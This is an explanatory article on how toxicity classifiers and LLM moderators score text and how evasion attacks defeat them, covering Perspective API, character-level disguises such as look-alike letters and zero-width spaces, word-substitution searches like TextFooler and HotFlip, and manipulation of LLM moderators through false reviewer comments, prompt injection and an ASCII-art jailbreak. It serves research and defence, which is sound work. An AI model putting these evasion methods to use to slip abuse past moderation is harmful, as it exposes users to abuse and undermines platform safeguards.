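# Adversarial robustness of toxicity classifiers across languages

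## How automated moderation reads and scores text

A toxicity classifier is a model that gives a text a score or label for abuse, hate or similar harm. Social networks, newspaper comment sections and forums use these classifiers because they receive more posts than people could read. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 1.14 billion posts in ten months from Bluesky, a much smaller network than Facebook. Platforms use the score to help decide whether to hide a post, leave it up or send it to a human moderator.

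Some users disguise abusive wording so that people can still read it but the classifier misses it. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps giving the right answer when someone does this. Researchers have tested it far more in English than in any other language, so it is unclear whether attacks and defences that work in English also work in other languages. That depends a good deal on how the classifier processes text.

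### From comment to decision

Most current models use a subword tokeniser to split a comment into pieces from a fixed list, which developers drew up before training the model. Common words have their own piece, while the tokeniser splits rarer words into fragments. In the comment "You absolute muppet", for example, "muppet" might become "mup" and "pet". Each piece has a number in the list, and the model works only with these numbers, so a misspelling reaches it as different numbers.

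For each number, the model looks up a vector, a row of several hundred values set during training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts every vector based on the others, so "pet" after "mup" ends up with different values from "pet" in "pet shop". This part of the model, the encoder, outputs a single vector *h* for the whole comment.

A small final layer turns *h* into a score. It computes a weighted sum, *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*). If *z* is 1.4, the score is about 0.80. To train the model, developers run thousands of human-labelled comments through it, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights *w* and *b* whenever the score differs from the label. It usually adjusts the encoder's weights as well.

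A score of 0.80 can be read as a probability only if roughly 80 of every 100 comments with that score are abusive. A model with this property is called calibrated, but many models are not calibrated.

Whoever runs the site then chooses the score thresholds for action. Our imaginary forum hides anything that scores 0.9 or more, publishes anything below 0.6 and sends the rest to a moderator, including the muppet comment. Real systems work in much the same way. The forum software Discourse had an official plugin that let administrators set thresholds for warning authors before they posted and for flagging posts to moderators. More elaborate systems estimate how reliable each decision is. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026) trained a second model to predict from a large language model's output when its moderation decision was likely to be wrong, so that people could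 review the risky cases and software could handle the rest.

### Two kinds of mistake

A false negative is an abusive comment that the system lets through, and a false positive is a harmless comment that it flags. The table below uses made-up counts to show both for 100 comments, 20 abusive and 80 harmless, on a site that hides every comment scoring at or above a single threshold.

| Threshold | Abusive, hidden | Abusive, missed (false negatives) | Harmless, hidden (false positives) | Harmless, published | Recall | Macro F1 |
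|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 76 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 17 | 3 | 16 | 64 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Recall is the share of abusive comments that the system catches. In the first row, it catches 12 of 20, so recall is 0.60. Precision is the share of hidden comments that are actually abusive, here 12 of 16, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 for the abusive class. The same formula gives 0.93 for the harmless class. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.80.

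Researchers prefer macro F1 to accuracy because abuse is the smaller class. A useless system that published everything would classify 80 of these 100 comments correctly, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 catches five more abusive comments but hides twelve more harmless ones. Recall rises while macro F1 falls, and which threshold is better depends on which mistake the operator considers worse. The threshold also affects what counts as a successful attack. If someone respells an insult and its score drops from 0.75 to 0.65, the comment gets past a site with a threshold of 0.7 but is still caught by one with a threshold of 0.4.

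Abuse makes up a smaller share of real traffic than of the data in the table, so more of the posts a classifier hides will be harmless. Majumdar and colleagues checked 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and judged 2.7% unsafe. At the error rates in the table's first row, a system would hide about 16 unsafe posts and 49 harmless ones in such a sample. Operators therefore have a strong reason to set thresholds high and accept the misses. On the random posts, Bluesky's own moderation had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.12. The best large language model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. These figures cover posts with images as well as text, and human moderators apply Bluesky's labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The 0.12 is therefore the recall of a whole moderation service, not of a toxicity classifier.

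### Word lists, encoders and LLM moderators

The muppet comment went through a fine-tuned encoder, one of three kinds of system in use. The oldest kind, the word list, flags any post that contains a listed term. A list that includes "muppet" hides the insult, but it also hides a parent's question about the puppet show and misses "you absolute potato". *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes lists as ignoring context and easy to defeat by paraphrase, disguised spelling or dialect. Lists are cheap, though, and anyone can see why a post was hidden.

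Fine-tuned encoders start from a general model trained on huge amounts of unlabelled text, typically by filling in blanked-out words. Developers then train it further on labelled comments. Some encoders are monolingual, such as the original English BERT. Others, such as mBERT and XLM-R, are multilingual and handle about a hundred languages in one model. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out that these encoders are rigid because they learn one labelling scheme from one body of data, so a change in the site's rules can mean collecting and labelling new examples.

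An LLM moderator is a general large language model prompted or fine-tuned to judge whether a post breaks a policy. The operator can put the rules into the prompt and edit them at will. These rules can be long; Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. In their tests, adding specific rules to the bare label definitions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Fine-tuning a model for safety work does not always improve it. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, while the general model it is built on scored 0.44.

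LLM moderators are relatively expensive. Running Gemini over the 4,000 posts in that benchmark cost between $26 and $49, or about a cent a post, which is a lot for a service with hundreds of millions of posts a month. Small classifiers therefore remain attractive. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a multilingual one that the Singapore government has deployed to screen text going into and out of language models. It runs a light classifier on ready-made text vectors and processes about 300 tokens a second, or several short comments, on a single ordinary processor. Some recent products combine features of both approaches. Mazzoni and Failla tested two, Jev and Laya, that take a written policy as an LLM does and return only a choice or score as a classifier does. Jev often matched specialised systems, but its confidence values were not consistently calibrated.

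Public evidence on which kind is most common now is patchy and mostly about one company, Meta. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) treats classifiers plus human reviewers as the existing arrangement and LLM moderation as what Meta and others are moving towards. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would phase in "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and keep people on the highest-risk decisions.

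The change seems to have come faster than that. In June the *Financial Times*, citing four people with knowledge of the matter, reported that LLMs had already taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review this year. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) summarizes that report in Chinese. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) repeats the report's target of more than 90% for some formats by the end of the year.

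Those percentages count requests for human review, so LLMs seem to be mostly replacing human reviewers. The figures don't show that the classifiers that sort posts beforehand have been removed. Where a classifier sorts posts first, a disguised insult that scores low can evade review, because neither the reviewer nor the LLM sees it unless another user reports it.

Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that the company's new systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Both could be true, because an average over all languages is weak evidence about any single language.

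### Judging a language without labelled examples

Labelled data is plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages. According to *A survey on multi-lingual offensive language detection* (Mnassri, Farahbakhsh and colleagues, 2024), researchers working outside English first built a separate model for each language. Later research turned to models that draw on data from languages with more of it. In the most ambitious form, zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, developers train a classifier on one language and use it on another for which it had no labelled examples.

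A toxicity classifier can work across languages because of how a multilingual encoder produces its vectors. All the encoder's languages share one list of subword pieces and one set of weights, and during pretraining the model fills in missing words in all of them. Some pieces appear in many languages, such as numerals, names and related words like English "idiot" and Spanish "idiota", and these shared pieces link the languages. Words that appear in similar surroundings also tend to get similar vectors, whichever language they belong to. As a result, "what an idiot" and "qué idiota" get similar vectors.

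When the small scoring layer is trained on English alone, it in effect learns a boundary through the space of vectors, with abuse on one side. The Spanish insult falls on the abusive side because its vector lies close to those of English insults, and the layer needs no information about the source language. Dan and colleagues credit the same two factors, the shared pieces and the multilingual pretraining. One public competition tested this ability by providing labelled training data in English and scoring entrants' systems on Spanish, Italian, Turkish, French, Portuguese and Russian.

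A multilingual classifier's vectors may not align equally well across languages, and its accuracy varies by language. An operator can instead translate every post into English and run an English classifier on the result, but translation can garble or soften the text.

### Perspective API

Jigsaw, the Google unit that organised that competition, also developed the Perspective API, the system that researchers in this field have attacked and measured most. A program run by a site or researcher sends Perspective a comment over the internet and gets back a toxicity score from 0 to 1, along with scores for attributes such as insult and profanity. Perspective covers eighteen languages, but Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found in *Toxic Bias* that it rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

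Perspective API became the standard partly because it was free. Jigsaw also published more about it than commercial rivals did about their services, including training data and descriptions of the model. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers involving the service, of which 223 use it as an instrument and 18 study it. They also list reasons these papers' results are hard to compare. The scores are uncalibrated. Researchers turned them into yes-or-no labels with improvised thresholds, such as 0.7, and often didn't report the threshold. Jigsaw also retrained the model without telling users; in one case, the number of test prompts that counted as toxic fell by a net 49%.

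Perspective's design also changed. According to Dan and colleagues, the newer version processes characters instead of subword tokens, because subword tokenisation works poorly on odd spellings and mixed scripts. Attacks on Perspective from before and after this change therefore targeted different models with the same name.

Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026 and will offer no direct help with moving to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that date, researchers will be unable to rerun earlier experiments on Perspective or test new attacks against it. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which preserves a baseline for those texts, but the archive won't provide scores for new misspellings of them.

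## What an evasion attack is

In February 2017, soon after Jigsaw launched Perspective, Hosseini, Kannan and two colleagues at the University of Washington typed "It's stupid and wrong" into its demonstration page and got a toxicity score of 89%. When they swapped two letters to make "stuipd", the score fell to 17%. They published this and eight similar examples in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). Jigsaw has changed the model since, but the example has all the parts of an evasion attack.

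An evasion attack starts with a text *x* that readers consider toxic and the classifier flags. An attacker changes *x* into a second text, *x′*, without changing the classifier. The attack succeeds if readers still consider *x′* toxic but the classifier now classifies it as harmless. If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's score for *x* and *t* is the site's threshold, a successful attack has *f*(*x*) ≥ *t* and *f*(*x′*) < *t*.

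Many definitions also require the change to be too small for people to notice. *HateBench* (2025), which tested eight hate speech detectors and attacked three, includes this condition. It suits images, where an attacker can alter pixels invisibly. In text, readers notice a misspelling such as "stuipd" at once, but that doesn't matter to the person posting abuse as long as the message gets across. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether tiny changes are a realistic model of security threats at all.

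### Hard cases

Changing "You absolute muppet" to "You made a mistake" is not an evasion, because the insult is gone and the classifier is right to let the message through. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that a change defeats the purpose of an attack if it alters the correct answer along with the model's answer. Rewrites that only soften the insult are harder to judge. "You're not the sharpest tool in the box" is still an insult, but some sites would allow it, and on those sites the rewrite isn't an evasion.

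A disguise also fails if nobody can read the text. Replacing every letter with a random symbol may get the text past the classifier, but readers won't understand the insult. Most disguises are somewhere in between, and the only sure test is to ask people whether they can still read the text. That is slow and expensive. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), researchers therefore use automatic substitutes, such as a limit on the number of changed words or a measure of similarity in meaning.

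Whether a code word counts as evasion depends on whose reading of the comment is used. If a clique on a forum calls people it despises "teapots", its members read an insult, while an outside moderator reads a harmless remark. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes a political example on the Chinese network Weibo, where activists replaced censored keywords with words that sound the same. If a study's annotators are outsiders, they will label the teapot comment harmless, and the results will show no evasion even if members understand the insult and the classifier misses it. Over time, "teapot" may become the clique's usual term. Its members are then no longer disguising a plainer insult, so a classifier's failure to flag the comment is an ordinary false negative.

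A typo can have the same effect as an attack. If a user mistypes "stupid" as "stuipd", the classifier receives exactly the text that Hosseini and colleagues gave it. The user's intention still matters for measurement. Typos are more or less random, so their effect is an average of *f*(*x′*) over many possible changes, whereas an attacker looks for a change with a low score. A classifier that copes well with typos may therefore still be easy to attack. Hosseini and colleagues found Perspective somewhat robust to random misspellings of toxic words, even though the misspellings they chose fooled it.

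### Poisoning, jailbreaks and false alarms

The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates evasion, which happens after a model is in use, from poisoning, which happens during training. Perspective's demonstration page let visitors suggest corrections to its scores. Hosseini and colleagues warned that if Jigsaw trained the model on those suggestions, attackers could teach it that certain insults were harmless. If that worked, the model would accept "muppet" even in its normal spelling.

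A jailbreak is an attempt to make a chatbot produce something its developer has forbidden. Jailbreaks and evasion attacks can use the same kind of trick. NIST cites an attack in which chatbots refused a request when a forbidden word was in plain letters, but gave harmful answers when the word was drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters. The distinction is somewhat less clear for LLM moderators, which are generative models used as classifiers. Disguising an insult so that an LLM moderator rates it as harmless is evasion, but a post that instructs the moderator to approve it is a prompt injection, which NIST covers under attacks on generative AI.

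The reverse of evasion is getting harmless text flagged, for instance to silence an opponent. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directions in a set-up where an LLM moderator judges a post, a human reviewer comments and the LLM judges again. The researchers wrote false reviewer comments, some arguing that a hateful post was harmless ("whitewashing") and others that a normal post was hateful ("smearing"). Neither attack changes the post or the model's weights, but whitewashing has the same result as evasion.

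All four models in the main tests, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, became less accurate. Most lost more accuracy on normal posts than on hateful ones, though Llama 3.1 8B tended to show the reverse. On one of the two English datasets, a comment that combined a shifted definition of hate with a misleading explanation cut accuracy by an average of 69.7% of its original value on normal posts and 23.1% on hateful posts. A test that used only hateful posts would have missed most of the lost accuracy. Telling two of the models to judge afresh, without relying on the reviewer, restored only part of it. Newer models may behave differently.

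### The first attacks on toxicity classifiers

Attacks on text classifiers are older than toxicity classifiers. NIST dates the first evasion attacks on machine-learning spam filters to 2004. In Hosseini and colleagues' nine examples, doubling or swapping letters, or putting dots or spaces inside a word, lowered toxicity scores from 79–91% to 2–20%. Respellings that worked in one sentence tended to work in others, so an attacker could collect them in a dictionary.

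By the following year, most of the examples no longer worked. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) retested them for *All You Need is "Love"*, and the "stuipd" sentence was back up at 0.82. Only one of the nine scored below 0.40, the range Perspective described as unlikely to seem toxic. The team then got all nine below 0.40 by removing the spaces between words and adding the word "love".

They also tried six simpler attacks on seven classifiers from earlier research. Five of these classifiers looked up whole words in a fixed vocabulary. Removing the spaces turned a comment into one long unknown word, and the F1 score for hateful text dropped to 0.01 or less on all five. The other two used short runs of characters, and their scores fell from 0.75 to about 0.55.

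Adding "love" exploits a different weakness. A message that contains abuse is abusive even if the rest of it is friendly, but a classifier that simply weighs friendly words against abusive ones counts the friendly words as offsetting the abuse.

*Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which concentrates on negated insults, reports that Perspective had not improved significantly since 2017. Hosseini and colleagues had found that "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%. The 2026 result seems to contradict the 2018 retest, but Jigsaw may have fixed many of the respellings and left the problem with "not" unfixed.

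### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each possible change to a text would affect its score. Security researchers use these attacks mainly to estimate the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send texts to the model but knows little or nothing about how it works. Some attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights.

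Black-box attackers differ in how much of the classifier's output they see. Perspective returns a score, so an attacker can tell that a change has helped even if the text is still over the threshold. A forum user usually sees only whether the post appears. Some attackers can't query the model at all before they post, and *Q-FAKER* (2025) presents an attack designed for them.

Attackers can get around the lack of access by building a copy of the classifier. For *HateBench*, researchers collected Perspective's answers to several thousand texts and trained their own model to imitate them. The copy agreed with Perspective on 95.5% of test texts. They then searched for changes that fooled the copy and tried the changed texts on Perspective. These fooled the copy 99% of the time but Perspective only 47% of the time, so two models that agree on nearly all ordinary text can evidently have different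 weak points. The same attack run directly on Perspective succeeded 97% of the time, while using the copy's internal workings raised the 47% only to 49%.

In exchange, the attacker needed only one query to Perspective for each finished text, not counting the thousands of answers used to train the copy. Training on fewer answers weakened the attack. Against TweetHate, another of the three detectors, the success rate was 50% with the full set and 23% with 100 answers.

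### Searching for the words that matter

Most attacks that have access to scores follow the same pattern. They find the words that the score depends on, change those words and check that the meaning has survived. To find the important words, the attacker removes each one in turn and records how far the score falls:

importance of word *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without word *i*)

Take the comment "You are a complete muppet" on a site with a threshold of 0.7. The scores here are invented.

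| Text sent to the classifier | Score | Drop from original |
|---|---|---|
| You are a complete muppet | 0.86 | – |
| are a complete muppet | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| You a complete muppet | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| You are complete muppet | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| You are a muppet | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| You are a complete | 0.22 | 0.64 |

Nearly all of the score depends on "muppet", so the attacker changes that word first. "Muppett" scores 0.79, and the site still hides the comment. "Poppet" scores 0.12, but it is a term of endearment, so the comment is no longer an insult. A check that only counted changed letters would still accept it, because it differs from "muppet" by two letters. "Mup pet" scores 0.58 and people can still read it, so the attack has succeeded after nine queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and three for the new spellings.

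If the attacker saw only verdicts, they could still identify "muppet" here, because removing it is the only deletion that gets the comment published. But if either insult in "You muppet, you potato" is enough to get the comment hidden, no single deletion changes the verdict. The attacker then has to try combinations of deletions, which takes more queries.

Published attacks automate these steps. *Implications of Minimum Description Length for Adversarial Attack in Natural Language Processing* (Tiwari and Zhang, 2024) describes two such attacks, BERT-Attack and TextFooler. BERT-Attack replaces each word with a blank to measure its importance, then uses a language model to generate replacements. TextFooler deletes each word to measure its importance, as in the example, and looks for replacements with similar vectors. It keeps only candidates that are the same part of speech and that, by an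 automatic measure, don't change the meaning of the whole sentence too much. If a remaining candidate changes the verdict, the search ends. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the one that lowers the score most and goes on to the next word.

Similar vectors don't guarantee similar meanings, though. *HateBench* gives "trustworthy" and "assurance" as an example of a synonym swap, and the two aren't synonyms.

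Changes made without any search can fail completely. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a teaching study by Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, applied a fixed series of changes to a few spam messages. It swapped some characters, added spaces and put a friendly phrase at the end. The classifier, a small encoder, still classified every message as spam. The test was small and on a different task, but its result contrasts with those from 2018, when equally crude changes severely degraded the word-based models. How much an attacker needs to search depends a good deal on the classifier.

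### Characters, words and sentences

A character-level change keeps the wording and relies on the new spelling looking enough like the old one. A word-level change relies on similar meaning; *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes this about synonym swaps. The spelling stays correct, so a spell-checker can't undo the change, but the tone can shift. A sentence-level change, usually a paraphrase by a language model, keeps only the gist. It reads the most naturally of the three but may lose the insult.

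*HateBench* ran attacks at all three levels on the same 120 texts, written by language models, so the levels can be compared. Three of the researchers also read a sample of the altered texts and judged whether each was still hateful towards the same group. The table shows the figures for Perspective. The last column multiplies the success rate by the share still hateful, which gives a rough estimate of how often an attack evaded the classifier and left the text hateful.

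| Attack | What it changes | Success rate | Average queries | Still hateful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | characters | 78% | 126 | 76% | 59% |
| TextBugger | characters and words | 85% | 194 | 85% | 72% |
| PWWS | words | 93% | 504 | 71% | 67% |
| TextFooler | words | 97% | 329 | 73% | 71% |
| TextFooler, sparing group names | words | 85% | – | 95% | 81% |
| Paraphrase | whole text | 82% | 19 | 35% | 29% |

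Word-level attacks have the highest success rates, and TextFooler ranks first, but much of its lead disappears after the human check. The detectors' scores depended heavily on words for identity groups, so TextFooler often replaced those words, and the text no longer attacked the same people. When the researchers barred TextFooler from changing those words, its success rate fell by 11 points, but nearly all the texts stayed hateful. This restricted version has the highest figure in the last column. Small differences in that column mean little, because the human check covered only 30 texts per attack on each detector.

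Word-level attacks also need the most queries. They use most of these to rank the words, and these texts were much longer than the muppet comment. PWWS needed about 500 queries per text, which would be hard to hide on a real site because each query is nearly a copy of the last. DeepWordBug needed only 126, but its output was the least fluent of the five by an automatic measure. A defender can also look for odd spellings.

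Paraphrasing takes the attacker little effort because the language model rewrites everything at once and the attacker only has to check the result. It worked poorly here, but the paraphraser had three billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. These figures are weak evidence of what a current model could do if it did not refuse the request.

### Why success rates don't compare

Papers on evasion usually report an attack success rate, but these rates are hard to compare, first because studies differ on which texts they count. The imaginary forum in the earlier table, with its threshold at 0.7, hid 12 of 20 abusive comments. Suppose an attack gets 9 of those 12 through. The success rate is 75% if the study counts only comments that the classifier originally caught, 45% if it divides the 9 by all 20 abusive comments, and 85% if it also counts as successes the 8 that the classifier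 had missed from the start.

*HateBench* had a similar problem. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated its attacks for *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and found that *HateBench* had used two thresholds for OpenAI's moderation model, a low one to choose the texts and a higher one to judge the attacks. Six of the 120 texts therefore counted as harmless before anyone had changed them. Becker and colleagues think this probably inflated the success rates. But the published rates for that model match whole numbers of texts out of 114, not 120, so the attack software may have skipped those six.

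The choice of texts affects the measured success rate even without such a slip. When Becker and colleagues reran the attacks on the original 120 texts, most success rates were within one percentage point of the published ones. When they drew a new random sample of 120 from the same dataset, the rates averaged 6.2 points lower. Chance could explain a good part of that drop, since a rate of 80% measured on 120 texts has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

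Thresholds also vary between studies. *HateBench* counted a text as evading Perspective when it scored below 0.356, and Gröndahl and colleagues used 0.40. Both are harder to score below than the 0.7 common in other studies. Hosseini and colleagues set no threshold and reported only the scores.

Query budgets and readability checks differ just as much. An attack that can try 500 versions of a text will usually beat one limited to 20, whatever the classifier. *Q-FAKER* allows no queries to the target, uses 1,000 texts from each dataset and judges quality by automatic measures of similarity, fluency and grammar. Its success rates are not comparable with TextFooler's 97% because the tasks differ. That 97% would fall to about 71% if only texts that stayed hateful counted.

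Comparisons within one study are safer, because every attack is tested on the same texts, with the same thresholds and checks. In Becker and colleagues' reruns, the success rates changed, but the ranking of the attacks hardly did. Word-level attacks still had the highest success rates, and OpenAI's newer moderation model was only slightly harder to evade than the one it replaced.

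## Why small changes to characters work

Anyone who knows the word "stupid" can read "stuipd" almost as quickly. But a toxicity classifier receives each word only as a list of numbers that stand for pieces of the word, and the lists for these two spellings may have no numbers in common.

### From one familiar piece to several rare ones

A tokeniser's list of pieces reflects how often strings of letters occur in ordinary text. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), one of the most widely used methods, starts with single characters. It finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text, joins them into a new piece and repeats this many thousands of times, so common words end up as single pieces. When the tokeniser processes a comment, it applies the same joins. A swapped letter blocks some of these joins, so a word that was one piece is split into several shorter ones.

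*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives an example from the tokeniser of Gemma 2, a Google language model. In the sentence "This is a string, or is it?", the word "string" is one piece, number 2067. Writing it as "sTRIng" splits it into three pieces, numbers 485, 3475 and 8642. Odd capitals throughout the sentence turn nine numbers into thirteen, and only four of the original nine remain. Many toxicity classifiers convert text to lower case first, which would undo this change, but a misspelling causes the same kind of split. The effect is so regular that *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes detecting disguised text by measuring the average number of characters per piece.

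"Stupid" occurs often in comments that people have labelled as abusive, so training gives it a vector that raises the score. The new pieces, such as "stu", "ip" and "d", also occur in "student", "ship" and thousands of other harmless words, so they are weak evidence of abuse. The encoder's layers handle rare words by combining their pieces into something meaningful, but this works well only for combinations that were reasonably common in training.

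If Perspective used the scoring formula from the first section, the drop in its score from 0.89 to 0.17 when Hosseini and colleagues changed "stupid" to "stuipd" means that the weighted sum *z* fell from about 2.1 to −1.6. Only that word changed, so it had provided nearly all the evidence of toxicity.

The effect of a misspelling on how a word is split into pieces is also hard to predict. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) point out that swapping two letters can change the pieces of one word quite differently from those of another. A model that has learned to recognise "stuipd" may therefore not recognise "mupept".

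Some tokenisers are easier to attack than others. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, the security company HiddenLayer tested an attack that alters words so that the tokeniser splits them badly. It found that models using BPE or a related method, WordPiece, were vulnerable, while models using a third method, Unigram, were not. *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (2024) lists RoBERTa as a BPE model, BERT and DistilBERT as WordPiece models and ALBERT as a Unigram model. The multilingual encoder XLM-R also uses Unigram. A Unigram tokeniser compares whole ways of dividing a word and picks the most probable one, so a stray letter is less likely to spoil the rest of the split. HiddenLayer's result covers only one attack, so it doesn't show that Unigram models can cope with every disguise below.

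### Five kinds of change

The table shows five ways of disguising "stupid". The pieces are illustrative, since real splits vary from one tokeniser to another.

| Change | Example | Possible pieces | Do readers notice? | Does simple normalisation undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing noise | stuipd | stu, ip, d | Yes | Partly, with a spell-checker |
| Digit for a letter | stup1d | stup, 1, d | Yes | Often, with a list of substitutions |
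| Spacing | stu pid | stu, pid | Yes | Sometimes |
| Look-alike letter | "stupid" with a Cyrillic "i" | stup, unknown, d | Rarely | If the letter is on the list |
| Character that doesn't display | "stupid" with a zero-width space inside | stu, unknown, pid | No | Usually, by deleting it |

Typing noise (swapped, missing, extra or repeated letters) relies on the word staying recognisable. Simple rules catch some of it. The clean-up step in Kurita and colleagues' experiments turned "stupiiiiddddd" into "stupid" but left "iidiot" alone, because the rule applied only to longer runs of a letter. A spell-checker catches more, but it can't help when the misspelling is itself a word, such as "duck" in place of a swear word.

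Digits work because they resemble letters, as in "stup1d", or sound like part of a word, as in "gr8". A normaliser can change them back to letters, but "1" can stand for "i" or "l", and posts also contain real numbers.

Spacing changes work because the tokeniser uses spaces to find words. An extra space cuts a word in two, and removing all the spaces leaves one long string. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, suggest using a dictionary to recover the words from such a string. They note that this can give more than one answer, since "nowhere" could be read as "now here" or "no where".

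Look-alike letters work because computers identify characters by number rather than by appearance. Unicode, the standard that assigns these numbers, gives the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "a" different ones, even though most fonts draw them the same way. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) points out that language models of the time generally did not represent visual similarity, so two identical-looking letters were as unrelated as "a" and "q". If the look-alike is missing from the tokeniser's list, the model may receive a generic marker for "unknown", as *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) also describes. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of confusable characters that a normaliser can use, but Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, who described this class of attack in *Bad Characters* (2021), consider a complete mapping daunting. Unicode covered 143,859 characters at the time.

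Some characters take up no space on the screen. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identified 24 that an attacker could use, including the zero-width space, and describes how attackers put such characters into malicious links in 2018 to get past Microsoft's email filters. Deleting these characters is usually safe, although some writing systems need a few of them.

Boucher and colleagues also describe two related tricks that simple deletion doesn't undo. Unicode's control characters for mixing left-to-right and right-to-left scripts can make text display in a different order from how it is stored. If a normaliser only deletes these characters, the letters stay in the wrong order. A backspace character can hide an extra letter from readers, and deleting only the backspace leaves that letter in the text. In both cases, the normaliser has to apply the character's effect before removing the character.

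The backspace trick is hard to spread by copying and pasting because most systems don't copy deleted letters to the clipboard. Look-alikes and zero-width characters are more durable. In a check for *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), both survived delivery over SMS and its successor, RCS, and displayed identically on Android phones and iPhones.

### How people read through the disguise

People recover a disguised word from its shape, its sound and the words around it. "Stup1d" looks nearly the same as "stupid", "stoopid" sounds the same, and the context in "you absolute m\*ppet" leaves few other possibilities. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* found that visual changes such as look-alike letters affected people only mildly or not at all, but substantially reduced the performance of language models.

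Scrambled words take more effort to read, but earlier research found that people can still read fairly long ones, especially if the first and last letters stay in place. Kurita and colleagues relied on this finding, keeping those two letters fixed and moving the others only within groups of three. They also added look-alike characters, common misspellings and repeated harmless phrases. Ten people then rated 200 comments, with no one seeing both versions of the same comment. Raters found the original more toxic than the disguised version in 14% of cases, and the difference between the two sets of ratings was not statistically significant.

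This ability has limits. Short words offer few clues. "gti" could be "git", a typo for "get" or a car. A reader who has never met "muppet" as an insult can't restore it from a scramble. Heavy disguise also slows readers down. "You complete mupp3t" is easy to read, but "y0u c0mpl3t3 mupp3t, y0u 4r3 4 d1sgr4c3" takes longer. Wunderlin (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection*, remarks that a text with every word altered can exhaust even human readers. People who want to insult someone tend to disguise only the offensive word, whereas experiments often alter the whole comment. High success rates for heavy disguises may therefore overstate the problem on real sites.

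### Experiments from 2019 to 2022

Most of the detailed experiments are several years old and used now-dated models, but they are still the best evidence on how character changes work.

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, started from HotFlip, a white-box attack on models that process text one character at a time. HotFlip uses the model's gradient, which shows how the model's error *L* would respond to a slight change in each part of the input. The estimated effect of replacing character *a* at position *i* with character *b* is

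∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢᵇ − ∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢᵃ

where *x*ᵢᵇ is the input slot for character *b* at position *i*. The attacker wants the largest error, so HotFlip picks the replacement with the highest value. A comment of 100 characters, with 95 alternatives for each, has 9,500 possible single replacements, and one gradient calculation ranks them all. The ranking is only an estimate, because replacing a letter isn't a slight change. HotFlip therefore keeps several promising versions of the text at each step and continues from those, which makes it slow.

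Gil and colleagues trained a second neural network to imitate this search. They ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic Wikipedia comments against their own toxicity model and recorded every replacement. The second network learned to predict which character to replace and what to replace it with. Its best version needed 5.05 replacements on average to change the toxicity model's classification, compared with 4.5 or 4.6 for versions of HotFlip that took 19 to 39 times as long. Replacing random characters took 56 replacements. A few comments full of repeated swear words raised these averages; the other 85% needed fewer than two replacements from the second network, or about 25 random ones.

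The team then disguised 136 toxic comments until their own model no longer classified them as toxic, and sent the results to Perspective. The average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments fell below 0.7, where the toxic range began, though some of these were still in the range that Perspective treated as uncertain. A comment that began "This article sucks" went from 0.93 to 0.22 when "sucks" became "xuxks". In a separate check on a slightly weaker version of the attack, people judged 87.6% of the disguised toxic sentences to be toxic, compared with 89.8% of the originals.

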